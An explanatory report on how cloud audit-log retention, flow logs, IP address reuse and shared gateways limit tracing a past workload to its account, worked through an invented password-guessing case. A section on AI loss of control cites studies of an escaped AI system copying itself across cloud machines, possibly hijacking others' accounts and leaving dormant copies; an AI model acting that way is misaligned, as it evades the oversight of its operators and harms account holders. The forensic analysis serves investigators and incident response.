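# How log retention and short-lived cloud machines limit tracing a past workload to its account

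## What it takes to name the account behind a past workload

In cloud computing, providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out machines in their data centres over a network, sometimes for years and sometimes for a few minutes. Customers use these machines to run workloads. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a workload as a computational task, meaning a particular piece of software running on a particular hardware configuration. Examples include training an AI model and serving a trained model to its users.

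Workload attribution means identifying the customer account that ran a given workload. Providers use accounts to bill customers and grant access. Azure calls an account a subscription, and Google Cloud uses a project tied to a billing account. The question usually comes up because someone harmed by a rented machine wants to stop the harm or find out who is liable. By then the machine may be gone, leaving the provider with only the records that it or the customer kept.

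### From an address to a customer

In an invented case, the administrator of a small clinic reads through old server logs on 27 March. She finds that on 3 March, between 02:10 and 03:40 UTC, a machine at the internet address 203.0.113.40 tried several thousand passwords against the clinic's remote-login service. The public register of address holders shows that the address belongs to Amazon. The entry that ARIN, the registry for North America, publishes for abuse on Amazon's rental machines states that the activity comes from a "dynamic hosting environment". It lists the details a report should include, which are the source and destination addresses, the destination port, and an accurate timestamp with its time zone. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* has a similar list and adds log extracts that show the intensity and duration of the activity.

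AWS passes the administrator's complaint to the customer but does not tell the administrator who the customer is. The tracing therefore falls to the provider, or to an authority that can compel the provider to hand over records. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, written for customers who receive complaints, staff use "several factors" to attribute a resource to its owner, including the IP address that was active when the activity occurred. The FAQs don't name the other factors, but AWS's technical documentation shows which facts have to be linked, and the big providers work in broadly similar ways.

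The provider starts from the address and the time. A rented machine, virtual or physical, is called an instance, and it connects to the network through a network interface, which AWS's *Elastic network interfaces* (2025) describes as a virtual network card. The interface carries the addresses. An ordinary public address on EC2, the AWS service that rents out instances, is temporary. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing*, it comes from a shared Amazon pool, isn't tied to the customer's account, and returns to the pool when the customer stops or terminates the instance. Another customer may hold the same address later that day, so the provider also needs the time zone. Without one, "02:10" could refer to any of about two dozen different hours, and the address may have been reassigned between them. A customer can reserve a fixed address, which makes this step easier.

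Once the provider knows which interface held the address at 02:10, it must find the instance that interface was attached to. This is simple for an instance's primary interface, because nobody can detach it. But customers can move a secondary interface, along with its addresses, from one instance to another, so the provider needs to know which instance it was attached to on 3 March. AWS's *InstanceNetworkInterfaceAttachment* includes the time the attachment began and a flag for whether the interface is deleted with the instance. If the customer set that flag and has since terminated the instance, the interface can no longer be queried, and the provider must find the attachment in an older record.

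Customers must request instances through the control plane, the provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting resources. An audit log records who made each request to that interface and when. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records every request to EC2 as a "management event", including the request that launches an instance, with the operation, the date and time, and the details of the request. *CloudTrail concepts* defines an event as the record of an activity in an AWS account, so anyone who has the launch event can identify the account.

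AWS organizes its audit logs by account, so an investigator who has only an IP address does not know which log to search. A customer's own log can confirm a suspicion about that customer, but tracing an address to an unknown account requires an index across all customers, which only the provider can keep.

The audit log also leaves out most of what the clinic experienced. Work done inside or through rented resources, such as reading files or sending traffic, belongs to the data plane. CloudTrail can record some of this work, such as reads of stored files, as "data events", but only if the customer selects them. Password guessing against someone else's server would not appear even then, because the instance connected to that server over the internet without making a request to AWS's interface.

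The record that fits is a flow log, which summarizes network connections (addresses, ports, bytes, times) without their content. AWS's *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs* says that customers set up flow logs for their own network interfaces and choose where to store them. In one example format that AWS published on its news blog, a single line contains the source and destination addresses, the ports, the start and end times, the interface, the instance and the account number. One such line for 02:10 on 3 March would let the investigator go directly from address to account. But the line exists only if the customer created the flow log beforehand, and AWS's *Flow logs basics* notes that collection can take several minutes to begin after that, a large share of the time for a machine that runs for only ten minutes.

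To identify the person behind an account, the provider relies on the name, billing address and card details the customer supplied, and on the IP addresses from which users logged in. Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that they already collect all of this, though customers can falsify much of it. They rated billing data about the hardware itself (what the customer rented and for how many hours) as very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. The provider may therefore be certain which account rented the machine but have only an invented name and a stolen card to identify the person who used it. The account holder may also be a victim, if an intruder took over the account and launched the instance.

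### Why the past is harder than the present

If the clinic had complained at 02:30 on 3 March, while the attack was under way, most of these steps would have been easy. The provider's own systems would have held current records of the address, interface, instance and account. The customer could also have made up for any gap in the logging by switching on a flow log to capture the next hour's connections, or by copying the disk to examine the program doing the guessing.

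By 27 March none of that is possible if the customer has terminated the instance. Its address has gone back to the pool, and its memory is gone, along with any disk that was deleted with it. Logging can't be turned on retroactively, so the only records left are those that somebody was already keeping on 3 March and has not deleted since.

That gives a simple test for any single record, which can be called the window condition. Let R be the record's retention window, meaning how long its holder keeps it before deletion. Let D be the discovery delay, the time between the event and the moment when someone starts looking for its source. Let P be the time it then takes to get the record preserved, whether by an internal hold or by a preservation request (a legal demand to stop deleting specified records while the formal paperwork for access goes through). The record helps only if somebody had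 switched it on before the event and

D + P ≤ R.

It is easy to forget P, the time needed to stop a log from being deleted. If an investigator finds the right log on the last day of its retention window but needs a week to reach the person who can stop the deletion, the log will be gone by then.

An address can be traced to an account only if every necessary link between them has at least one record that passes this test. Extra records for one link don't make up for a missing record for another. The surviving records also have to share an identifier. For example, a record that gives an interface number can't be matched to one that lists only instance numbers unless something connects the two.

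Suppose D is 24 days and P is 5 days in the clinic's case, so the records must last 29 days, until 1 April. The case and the windows in this table are invented.

| What the provider must establish | Record | Window | Still there on day 29? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which interface held the address | Customer's flow log | 14 days | No |
| Which interface held the address | Provider's log of address assignments | 30 days | Yes, with one day to spare |
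| Which instance used the interface | Audit log | 60 days | Yes |
| Which account rented the instance | Billing record | 400 days | Yes |

The provider can name the account with one day to spare. Had the administrator read her logs two days later, the total would have been 31 days and the address assignments would have been deleted, even though the audit log would have lasted another month and the billing record another year. In general, the longest discovery delay that the chain can survive is the shortest window among its links minus P, using the longest window available for each link. Here that is 30 − 5 = 25 days. Keeping the address assignments for ten more days would raise this limit to 35 days, but keeping the billing record longer would not change it.

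Even without the address link, the billing records in this example would still list every account that was renting machines in the right data centres on the night of 3 March. That list might be short for a small provider or for a rare and expensive type of machine, but for a cheap general-purpose instance at a large provider it would be too long to help.

### The account and the activity

Even a complete chain shows only which account rented the machine. Determining what the machine was doing requires different and mostly more fragile evidence. In discussing the use of records after an incident, Heim and colleagues make a related distinction between attribution, which identifies the parties responsible, and forensics, which identifies the origin of the fault.

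Their survey of what providers collect shows that providers routinely hold customers' identity details and billing data. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic between machines to keep the service healthy, and some collect finer measurements, such as how busy each AI accelerator (a chip specialised for AI work) is. They typically cannot keep or inspect customers' code and data. This is by design, since customers would hardly hand over confidential work otherwise.

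Billing data puts an upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done. Someone who rented 8 accelerators for 10 hours had 80 accelerator-hours, too few to train a leading AI model. But the data doesn't show whether they trained a small model, served an existing one, or left the chips idle.

Finer measurements narrow down the type of workload. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used measurements from individual machines to distinguish AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy. They caution that the researchers mostly generated the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high for results reported to a regulator. Classification is harder still when a customer tries to disguise a workload. For a past workload, the measurements must also still be within their retention period, as with any other record.

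In the clinic's case, the provider may be able to say on 1 April which account rented the machine at 203.0.113.40, and for how long. The 14-day flow log, which would have shown the pattern of connections to the clinic and perhaps to other targets, expired on 17 March. The machine's disk and memory would have held any evidence of whether the customer wrote the password-guessing program or an intruder planted it on a badly secured machine.

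### AI systems outside their operators' control

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews to examine whether outsiders could use public traces to detect an AI system that has escaped human control. It rates detecting a system that copies itself across cloud infrastructure as highly valuable. It rates the feasibility as low, but high if investigators have regulatory access to non-public data. According to the paper, many of the most telling traces are in closed logs. The ratings are expert judgement, because there was no confirmed incident to test them against. The paper also notes that such a system might exploit a vulnerability to take over existing machines instead of paying for its own, in which case the account investigators traced would belong to a victim of the attack.

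Naming the account would still be useful in an AI loss-of-control incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment, which means cutting off the data centres, networks and other infrastructure the system depends on, and neutralisation, which must be finished before containment is relaxed. He worries that a contained system may have left dormant copies elsewhere. If so, responders need to know where the system ran last week as well as where it is running now, including on instances that no longer exist, because a copy could have left from any of them. The account also matters for stopping the system, since Heim and colleagues judge it highly feasible for a provider to cut off an account, but currently impossible to cut off one particular model without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

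## Audit logs: what is kept by default and what the customer must switch on

In the clinic example, the audit log linked an instance to the request that launched it and was kept for a made-up 60 days. The actual retention periods are 90 days at AWS and Azure and 400 days at Google Cloud. All three providers write this log for every customer at no charge, and customers cannot delete it early.

Billing records can also identify the account. The audit log adds which user, or at least which set of credentials, requested the machine, when, and from which internet address. Without these details, an investigator would struggle to tell a customer who rented a machine to attack the clinic from one whose password somebody had stolen.

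A missing log entry has three possible causes. The entry may never have existed, because the customer hadn't switched the log on or the provider doesn't log that kind of action. In that case, its absence is no evidence that the event didn't happen. The entry may have expired, although a copy may survive if the customer exported one. Or the account holder, or an intruder using the account holder's permissions, may have deleted it. Deleting a log usually takes a request to the control plane, which may have left an entry of its own. Customers also delete logs to save money, so a deletion isn't necessarily an attempt to hide something.

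### AWS

Every AWS account has a built-in CloudTrail event history. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, it holds the past 90 days of management events, and nobody can alter it. Each Region (a group of data centres in one area) has its own history, so if an intruder launches machines in a Region the owner never uses, the launches won't appear in the history of the owner's usual Region.

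In December 2017, AWS (2017) announced that customers could search 90 days of activity, up from 7. Under the old limit, the clinic attacker's activity would have disappeared from the searchable history on 10 March, more than two weeks before the administrator opened her logs. The announcement offered the past 90 days immediately, which suggests that AWS was already storing entries its customers could not see. AWS may still hold entries for longer than the 90 days customers can search.

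According to AWS, an entry records the request, who made it, and how the service responded. In an example AWS published of a user terminating an instance, the entry gives the account number, the access key, the time to the second, the address the request came from, the software that sent it, and the instance number. A launch request also specifies the type of machine, which determines the GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI accelerators) that come with it. The entry would therefore show that someone had rented a GPU machine, but not what the machine did once it was running.

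The clinic's logs recorded the machine's own address, 203.0.113.40, but the launch entry contains the address of whoever sent the launch request, perhaps a home or office connection. Each search of the AWS event history covers one account in one Region. Users can filter by time range and by one of six attributes (event name, user name, resource name, event source, event ID or resource type), but not by the machine's address, so an investigator first has to get the instance number from another record.

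The 90 days run from the request, which may be long before the harm. The window condition for a launch entry therefore needs another term. Let L be the time between the launch and the harmful event. The entry helps only if

L + D + P ≤ R.

When R is 90 days, the clinic's figures of 24 days for D and 5 for P mean that L can be at most 61 days. On this measure, a machine that ran for months is harder to trace than one that ran for ten minutes. If the customer launched the machine on 1 December and used it to attack the clinic on 3 March, the launch entry would already have expired by the night of the attack.

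The termination entry can make up for a missing launch entry, since it has the same account and instance numbers and its retention period starts later. If the customer terminated the machine on 20 March, that entry would remain until 18 June. But the termination entry in AWS's example doesn't include the machine type, so it would identify the account without showing what hardware the customer had rented. If a program had shut the machine down from inside, there would be no termination request to log.

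A customer who wants to keep events for more than 90 days can create a trail, which copies events to files in the customer's own storage. The files stay there indefinitely unless the customer sets a rule to delete them. AWS delivers the first copy of management events free and charges $2.00 per 100,000 events for further copies. The customer also pays for the storage.

AWS also offers CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store in which, according to AWS, customers could pay to keep events for up to ten years. It closed to new customers on 31 May 2026. AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* points them to CloudWatch, another AWS service, and says that data from before 2023 will not move across. An investigator looking into a 2022 event should therefore ask whether the customer still has the original store, even if they now use CloudWatch.

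Even a trail leaves out data events by default, although they are the part of CloudTrail that comes closest to showing what a machine was doing. If a machine trained a model on files in AWS storage, data events could show it reading the training files and periodically writing new ones as the training program saved its progress. They would record the requests and their times, but not the contents of the files.

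### Google Cloud

Google Cloud has four types of audit log. Admin Activity logs record requests that change a resource, such as creating a virtual machine (Google Cloud, *Cloud Audit Logs overview*). System Event logs record changes made by Google's own systems. Data Access logs record requests that read a resource's settings or that read or write the customer's own data. Policy Denied logs record requests that Google refused because they broke a security policy.

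Google keeps Admin Activity and System Event entries for 400 days in a store called `_Required`. Customers can't change that period, alter which entries go in, or delete the store. Google writes Admin Activity logs even for a customer who has disabled the logging interface. An entry for a launch on 3 March would last until early April of the following year. In the clinic's case, L could be as long as 371 days instead of 61.

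An Admin Activity entry contains the caller's IP address and identity, which is usually an email address. Google does not redact the identity for any request that changes something. A request to create a machine has to specify its type, so the entry should also show whether the machine had GPUs.

If a program on one rented Google machine requests another machine, the log entry shows the first machine's public address, if it has one. An investigator could use this to trace a program that copies itself from machine to machine, because each launch leads back to the machine that requested it. If the first machine had no public address and belonged to a different organisation from the one where the request took effect, Google replaces the address with a placeholder and the investigator loses this lead.

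Automatic scaling makes it harder to trace a machine to a person. When Google's systems add a machine to a group because demand has risen, they record this in the System Event log, and no user made the request. The investigator has to go back to the Admin Activity entry that shows who set up the group, which may be months older but will often still be within the 400-day retention period.

Most other logs go to a second store, `_Default`, which keeps them for 30 days by default. Customers can shorten this to one day or extend it to 3,650, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. They can also copy Admin Activity entries to a store of their own with the same range of retention periods, but the original record is still kept for 400 days.

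Policy Denied logs are on by default, but customers can exclude them from storage. Data Access logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. If a customer had turned on Data Access logs and left the retention period at 30 days, an investigator in the clinic's case would have had one day to spare.

Google also limits which of the customer's staff can read each type of log. The standard Logs Viewer role gives access to Admin Activity, System Event and Policy Denied entries, but reading Data Access entries in `_Default` requires the more privileged Private Logs Viewer role.

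### Azure

Azure's equivalent is the Activity Log, which records management operations such as creating a virtual machine and usually omits read-only requests. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* says that Azure collects these entries automatically, that customers can't change or delete them, and that Azure deletes them after 90 days. This is a more definite statement about retention than AWS's description of what customers can look up.

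Microsoft also notes that only the Activity Log records who created a resource. A customer who hasn't exported the log loses that information after 90 days, even if the machine is still running. An investigator could then find a machine attacking the clinic and confirm which subscription was paying for it, but Azure's logs would no longer show which user had created it four months earlier.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure's China regions includes a complete sample log entry, which lists the time, the resource, the operation, the caller's IP address, and the user's name and email address. It also shows that the user signed in with a password, which is useful if the account holder later claims the password was stolen. The sample concerns a support ticket and has no field for the size of a machine. To find the size, an investigator may need the log's "Change history" tab, which Microsoft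 illustrates with a virtual machine's size before and after a change.

To keep the log longer, the customer creates a diagnostic setting that sends a copy elsewhere, such as to a Log Analytics workspace, Azure's searchable log store. The customer can keep entries there for up to 12 years and pays only for the time beyond the first 90 days. Microsoft applies the same 90-day minimum to this copy.

Azure's resource logs record data-plane operations, such as making a request to a database or fetching a secret from a key vault (a store for passwords and encryption keys). Microsoft does not collect these logs until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. If an intruder created a machine in someone else's subscription and used it to collect stored passwords, the default logs would show that the machine was created but not which passwords it fetched.

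### Sign-in logs

An intruder who steals a password usually signs in before launching anything, so the sign-in record may be the best evidence that someone other than the account holder used the account. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists a sign-in to the AWS web console as a management event, so it appears in the 90-day event history. Google Cloud keeps its Login Audit logs in the `_Required` store for 400 days.

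Microsoft records sign-ins in a separate identity-management service, Microsoft Entra ID, which keeps them for 7 days on the free edition and 30 days on the two premium editions, P1 and P2. The same limits apply to Entra's own audit log, which covers changes such as adding a user. On the free edition, collection starts only when somebody first opens Entra ID or uses its reporting interface, so earlier sign-ins are not recorded there.

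In the clinic's case, a free-edition record of a sign-in on 3 March would have expired on 10 March. On a premium edition it would have lasted until 2 April, one day longer than the investigator needed. Upgrading after the discovery wouldn't help, because Microsoft says a customer who moves to a premium edition can see at most the seven days of records that the free edition still held. The Activity Log partly makes up for the loss, since its entry for the machine's creation includes the user's name and address and would last until 1 June. But if the intruder had first signed in three weeks earlier to look around, the Activity Log would be unlikely to show it.

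### The defaults compared

The table lists how long each log stays in the provider's standard store and the longest the customer can arrange to keep it, which in several cases means saving a copy.

| Log | On by default | Default window | Longest window | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS event history (management events) | Yes | 90 days | No fixed limit in trail files | AWS for the history; customer for storing copies |
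| AWS data events | No | None | No fixed limit in trail files | Customer |
| Google Admin Activity and System Event logs | Yes | 400 days | 3,650 days in a copy | Google for the original; customer for copies |
| Google Policy Denied logs | Yes, but customer can exclude them | 30 days | 3,650 days | Customer |
| Google Data Access logs | No, except for BigQuery | 30 days once on | 3,650 days | Customer |
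| Azure Activity Log | Yes | 90 days | 12 years in a copy | Microsoft for 90 days; customer after that |
| Azure resource logs | No | None | Depends on the destination | Customer |
| Microsoft Entra sign-in and audit logs | Yes, on the free edition from first use | 7 days free, 30 days premium | Longer if exported | Customer for a premium edition or exported copies |

If the harm follows the launch immediately, L is close to zero, and the longest discovery delay that each default retention period allows is that period minus five days for P. That is 395 days for Google's Admin Activity logs, 85 days for AWS's event history and Azure's Activity Log, 25 days for any log kept for 30 days, and 2 days for sign-in logs on the free edition of Entra.

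A machine's short life doesn't affect any of these figures, because the provider stores the entries separately from the machine. AWS typically delivers an event within 5 minutes, and Azure's entries usually appear within 3 to 20 minutes. A machine may therefore be deleted before its launch entry appears, but the entry will still be kept for the full 90 days.

These retention windows apply only to the three large providers. An investigator tracing a workload to a company that specialises in renting out GPUs would have to find out what that company logged at the time of the incident and how long it kept the logs.

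### What the account holder can remove

The customer can't alter or delete the built-in records in AWS's event history, Google's `_Required` store or Azure's Activity Log. This matters when the suspect is the customer, or an intruder with full control of the customer's account. Every other record in the table depends to some degree on the customer's choices.

AWS customers can stop or delete their trails at any time. AWS says the event history keeps collecting events even then, so stopping a trail affects only the data events it was recording and what is kept beyond 90 days. The request to stop or delete a trail is a control-plane request, so the history should show who made it and when. According to AWS, customers can also turn on a check that shows whether anyone has changed or deleted a trail's files since AWS delivered them. With that check, an investigator who finds a gap in the files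 can tell a deletion from a period with no activity.

A company with many AWS accounts can create an organisation trail from a central management account. AWS prevents the member accounts from changing or deleting the trail, and by default they can't open the stored files either. Google's customers can get a similar guarantee by locking a log store, which is irreversible and prevents anyone from deleting it.

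Companies use these measures to protect themselves against intruders and careless staff. They do little to help investigate someone who opened an account with a stolen card, because that person has no reason to lock anything or switch on extra logs. Investigators of a hijacked company account might find years of exported logs and a full set of data events. In an account set up to do harm, missing optional logs will more often have never been recorded than have expired, and the built-in entries may be all there is.

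Closing an account can also destroy records. *Amazon Web Services account closure and trails*, a page in AWS's documentation for its China regions, explains that a trail continues to exist after the closure but can no longer write files to storage in the closed account. AWS permanently deletes log stores in that account, including any CloudTrail Lake stores, typically after 90 days. If the trail wrote to a different account, such as the company's management account, the files remain and AWS continues to deliver events there. The page doesn't mention the event history, so it is unclear whether an investigator could still consult it after the closure. If the logs were stored in the closed account, P therefore has to fit within the time before AWS deletes them, even if the customer had chosen to keep them for years.

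### Why the busiest logs are optional

Google says it leaves Data Access logs off by default because they "can be quite large", and customers who switch them on may have to pay for them. AWS says data events are often high in volume and charges extra for them.

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events delivered to a trail. Suppose a customer trains an image model on a billion pictures, each stored as a separate file, and the training program requests each file once per pass over the data. Each pass generates a billion events and costs $1,000 to log, so ten passes cost $10,000, plus storage. If the customer packed the pictures into 10,000 large files and the program fetched each with a single request, logging a pass would cost one cent. Launching the machine generates one management event in both cases.

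Many customers running large training jobs could afford $10,000, but a provider would find it harder to justify paying to record that volume for every customer, when most will never need the entries. A handful of management events per machine costs little to keep, which is probably why all three providers can offer them free.

Confidentiality is another reason, though the documentation puts less weight on it. A log of every read and write can reveal a good deal about a customer's business, such as which datasets its staff use and when a project starts, even if it leaves out the contents of the files. Google's stricter role for reading Data Access entries reflects this sensitivity. Google also writes no audit entries for resources that people can reach without signing in, which it says helps protect end users' identities. If a customer publishes a model in a public storage folder, the audit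 log won't show who downloaded it.

Neither log volume nor confidentiality rules out a different default. Google leaves Data Access logging on for BigQuery despite the volume, and protects confidentiality by redacting callers' identities and addresses unless certain conditions hold. In its best-practice guide, Google advises customers to enable Data Access logs for other services where possible, because they help its support staff solve problems. In the guide's section on cost, however, it suggests that customers can probably do without these logs in development projects, where a customer would be likely to try out a new training run.

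## Flow logs and the reuse of IP addresses

Tracing the clinic's complaint depends on the customer's flow log, if there is one, and the provider's history of who held each IP address. The audit log can't replace either record.

### What a flow log records

Computers send data over a network in packets, each carrying a source address, a destination address, a source port, a destination port and a protocol number. A port is a number that lets one address handle many connections at once. A flow log counts the packets that share all five values during a fixed period, called the aggregation interval, and writes the totals as one record.

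According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each record covers at most 10 minutes of traffic, or 1 minute if the customer chooses. On machines built on Nitro, AWS's newer hardware for virtual machines, the limit is always 1 minute. The default record has 14 fields. Besides the source and destination addresses, the ports and the protocol, they include the account number, the network interface, the number of packets and bytes, the times of the first and last packets, and whether the customer's network rules let the traffic through. The default record leaves out the instance ID, which a customer can add, along with more than 20 other fields, by choosing a custom format. Without it, the investigator needs another record to show which instance was using the interface.

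In the clinic's case, a password-guessing program would probably open a new connection, with a new source port, for every few guesses. Several thousand guesses would leave hundreds or thousands of records, each showing a brief exchange of similar size with the clinic's remote-login port. None would contain a password or show whether a guess succeeded, although a much longer connection at the end might suggest that a guess had worked.

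The records would not contain 203.0.113.40. For IPv4, the older, shorter kind of internet address, AWS logs an interface's private address, which has meaning only inside the customer's network. The sample records in Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs* also show a private address on the customer's side. An investigator therefore has to search a customer's flow log for the clinic's address, which appears as the destination.

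Flow logs can also contain clues to what kind of work a machine was doing. An optional AWS field marks traffic over the Elastic Fabric Adapter, a fast link between machines that suits large training jobs. Another field identifies AWS services, such as the S3 file store, by their addresses. If a group of GPU machines exchanged data over the fast link for a week while reading steadily from S3, they were more likely training a model than serving one to the public. Serving would produce many connections from outside. A scientific simulation could leave much the same pattern as training, though.

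### What sampling leaves out

AWS does not sample flows, but it can still lose records. When traffic exceeds its internal capacity, AWS writes a record with the status SKIPDATA, and one such record can represent many lost flows. If the interface carried no traffic, the status is NODATA, so an investigator can tell a quiet period from a gap in the log. Microsoft says Azure's flow logs record all flows through a virtual network.

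Google Cloud records only a sample of packets. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs*, Google picks packets at a rate that varies with the load on the physical host, and customers can't adjust that rate. Google is more likely to catch connections that carry more packets. It then combines the sampled packets into entries, by default every 5 seconds, and keeps a share of the entries. Customers can set that share, which defaults to 50% or 100% depending on which Google interface they used to create the log. Google estimates the totals for packets it didn't capture and warns that the margin of error is higher for small or short-lived flows.

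Suppose Google's first stage catches 1% of short connections (an invented figure, since the real rate varies) and the customer keeps half of the entries. Each short connection then has a 0.5% chance of appearing in the log. An attacker who makes 3,000 of them will leave about 15 entries on average, and the chance of leaving none is about 3 in 10 million if Google samples each connection independently. A program that makes one brief connection, perhaps to fetch its instructions, will almost certainly leave no entry. An empty Google flow log is therefore good evidence against a sustained attack or a large download, but almost no evidence against a single short contact.

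Google's logs also omit incoming packets that a firewall rule blocked, so an intruder's failed attempts to get into the machine may not appear. Customers can filter the log to cover only certain machines or traffic. The entries don't show which side opened a connection, so an investigator has to infer it from the ports.

### Where the logs go and how long they last

On all three clouds, the customer has to create the flow log. Google Cloud customers do this by creating a configuration, which can cover anything from one subnet (a section of a network) to a whole organisation (*Configure VPC Flow Logs*).

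| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | No | No |
| Aggregation interval | 10 minutes or 1 minute; 1 minute or less on Nitro | 5 seconds by default, up to 15 minutes | Collected every minute |
| Coverage | All flows, except when AWS runs short of capacity | A sample | All flows |
| Where records go | Customer's CloudWatch Logs, S3 or Firehose | Cloud Logging, in the network's own project | Customer's storage account |
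| Default window | No expiry unless the customer sets one | 30 days | Depends on how the customer creates the log |

AWS typically delivers flow log records to CloudWatch Logs in about 5 minutes and to S3 in about 10, so they outlast the machine they describe. Cloudaware, which sells cloud-management software, says that Azure flow logs created from the command line have a default retention of 0 days, which means no limit, while Azure's web portal requires the customer to choose a number of days. Cloudaware's compliance check flags any retention period shorter than 90 days.

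On AWS and often on Azure, then, a flow log doesn't expire unless somebody has arranged for it to.

Azure customers can accidentally stop flow logging by changing the access keys of the storage account. Logging then stays off until someone disables it and enables it again. Changing keys is a sensible response to a break-in, so logging may stop just after the events that an investigator most wants to follow.

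Azure is also replacing network security group flow logs with virtual network flow logs. The older kind records traffic through a network security group, a set of rules that allow or block connections to a machine or subnet. According to Microsoft's *Flow logging for network security groups*, customers have not been able to create new logs of this kind since 30 June 2025, and Microsoft will retire the existing ones on 30 September 2027. Virtual network flow logs cover all supported workloads in a network at once.

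At retirement, Microsoft will delete the settings that produce the old logs but leave existing records in storage, where they will expire on the schedule the customer chose. A customer who does nothing will keep the old records and get no new ones. Someone investigating an incident from October 2027 may therefore find that the records stop on the retirement date, even though no one tampered with them. Until then, some customers may be running both the old and new logs, so the same connection can appear twice and double any count of the data sent.

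### What it costs to log a busy cluster

Customers pay for flow logs by volume. Microsoft, for example, gives each subscription 5 GB a month free, charges per gigabyte after that, and bills storage separately.

Suppose a company serves an AI model to the public from 1,000 machines, each handling 5,000 short connections a minute. Each connection produces two records, because the source and destination are reversed in the two directions, so the cluster produces 10 million records a minute. AWS's published sample record in the default format is about 115 characters long. At 120 bytes per record, the cluster generates 1.2 GB a minute, or 1,728 GB a day. Assume that collecting the records costs $0.50 per gigabyte and storing them uncompressed costs $0.03 per gigabyte per month.

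| Retention window | Collection per month | Storage per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $25,920 | $1,555 | $27,475 |
| 90 days | $25,920 | $4,666 | $30,586 |
| 400 days | $25,920 | $20,736 | $46,656 |

Keeping the records for 400 days instead of 30 would cost about $19,000 more a month, mostly for records that nobody will read. A customer can save money by shortening the window, but collection costs $25,920 a month regardless, so a customer trying to cut costs may well decide not to create the log at all.

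A training cluster is much cheaper to log, so cost is a weak reason for leaving a training run unlogged. If 1,000 machines each kept long-running connections to 50 others, each machine would produce 100 records a minute, 1% of the volume above, and keeping the records for 400 days would cost less than $500 a month.

### How quickly addresses change hands

IPv4 addresses are scarce, so providers reuse them. Eric Pauley and other researchers at Penn State studied this reuse in *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022). Over 101 days from March 2021, they rented more than 3 million servers in one AWS region, us-east-1. They kept each for 10 minutes, according to IT Brew's *Cloud squatters find data meant for previous tenants* (2022). They received 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the pool available there. The researchers neither sent nor requested any data,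 according to Penn State, but they received more than 5 million messages, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions and GPS locations. Other people's systems were still sending information meant for customers who had given up those addresses.

*Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) reports that AWS picks pseudo-randomly from its free addresses and waits 30 minutes before reusing one. It cites earlier studies in which Azure and Google Cloud also appeared to assign addresses at random.

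AWS waits at least 30 minutes before reassigning an address, and many customers keep the same address for months. The 2022 study measured how many addresses the researchers could collect, which doesn't show how long an ordinary customer keeps one. In the worst case, if each customer rented an address for 10 minutes and AWS reassigned it as soon as the wait ended, the address would go to a new customer every 40 minutes. A complaint that gave the date but not the time could then match 36 accounts.

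The wait before an address is reused gives some protection against inaccurate clocks. Suppose the clinic's clock ran 20 minutes fast and the attacker gave up the address immediately after the last guess. The complaint would give a time when nobody held the address, and AWS would have to consider the customers before and after. The complaint could match the next customer only if the clock was at least 30 minutes fast.

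Reuse also lets one attacker appear under many addresses. Pauley and colleagues modelled an attacker who uses a single account to hold 60 addresses at a time for 10 minutes each, in line with providers' limits on simultaneous rentals. That comes to 8,640 rentals a day, all of which lead back to the same account if the history of assignments is complete. An attacker could instead spread the rentals across many stolen accounts, and the addresses would lead to many different victims.

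To make this kind of harvesting harder, Pauley and colleagues proposed that providers first offer customers their own previously released addresses, and otherwise match addresses to customers with similar rental habits. In simulations, the method cut an attacker's success at finding addresses with exploitable leftovers by 83.8% compared with random assignment. It should also mean that fewer customers hold each address, so an imprecise timestamp would do less harm. Major providers had not adopted the method when the paper came out.

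A new holder of an address also inherits some of the previous holder's traffic and reputation. *Cloud Watching* (2023) analysed traffic to decoy servers at five cloud providers in 23 countries. Attackers aimed seven times as many exploits at addresses that had once hosted services listed by Shodan or Censys, two search engines for internet-connected systems, as at addresses that had never hosted one. Incoming attacks in a customer's flow log may therefore be due more to an earlier tenant's services than to the customer's own. A public blocklist entry without dates may likewise refer to something a previous customer did.

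### Shared gateways

Many cloud machines have no public address. They send their traffic through a gateway that replaces their private addresses with its own public one, a process called network address translation (NAT). If 500 machines share a gateway, all their traffic reaches its destination from the same address.

When the gateway belongs to a single customer, the provider can still identify the account, but finding which of the 500 machines guessed the passwords is harder. If the customer's flow log covers the machines' own interfaces, the investigator can search it for the clinic's address. If it covers only the gateway, a record in AWS's default format can show the gateway's address in place of the original source or final destination, and the instance field is blank even if the customer added it. Two optional fields keep the original addresses, so identifying the machine may depend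 on whether the customer added them to the log format months earlier.

If several customers share a gateway run by the provider, even an exact time and address may match several accounts. The source port can distinguish the connections, but only if the clinic logged it and the provider recorded which customer was using that port. ARIN's published list of details to provide in abuse reports about Amazon's machines includes the destination port but not the source port.

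Websites share addresses even more heavily. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, found that in February 2025 only 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains had an address to themselves. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace served almost 9.8 million domains. Someone who reports a harmful website, or an AI model offered through one, therefore needs to give the site's domain name, because millions of customers could share the address.

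Shared addresses also make it harder to identify the person who requested a machine. An audit log records the address the request came from, but mobile carriers often put many subscribers behind one address. Habib and colleagues sampled web requests that the network company Cloudflare handled on 26 February 2025. After they removed automated traffic, 5% of client addresses had sent 55% of the requests. Request counts don't show how many people were behind each address. Still, an investigator who traces the address in an audit log may end up with a phone company and a long list of subscribers.

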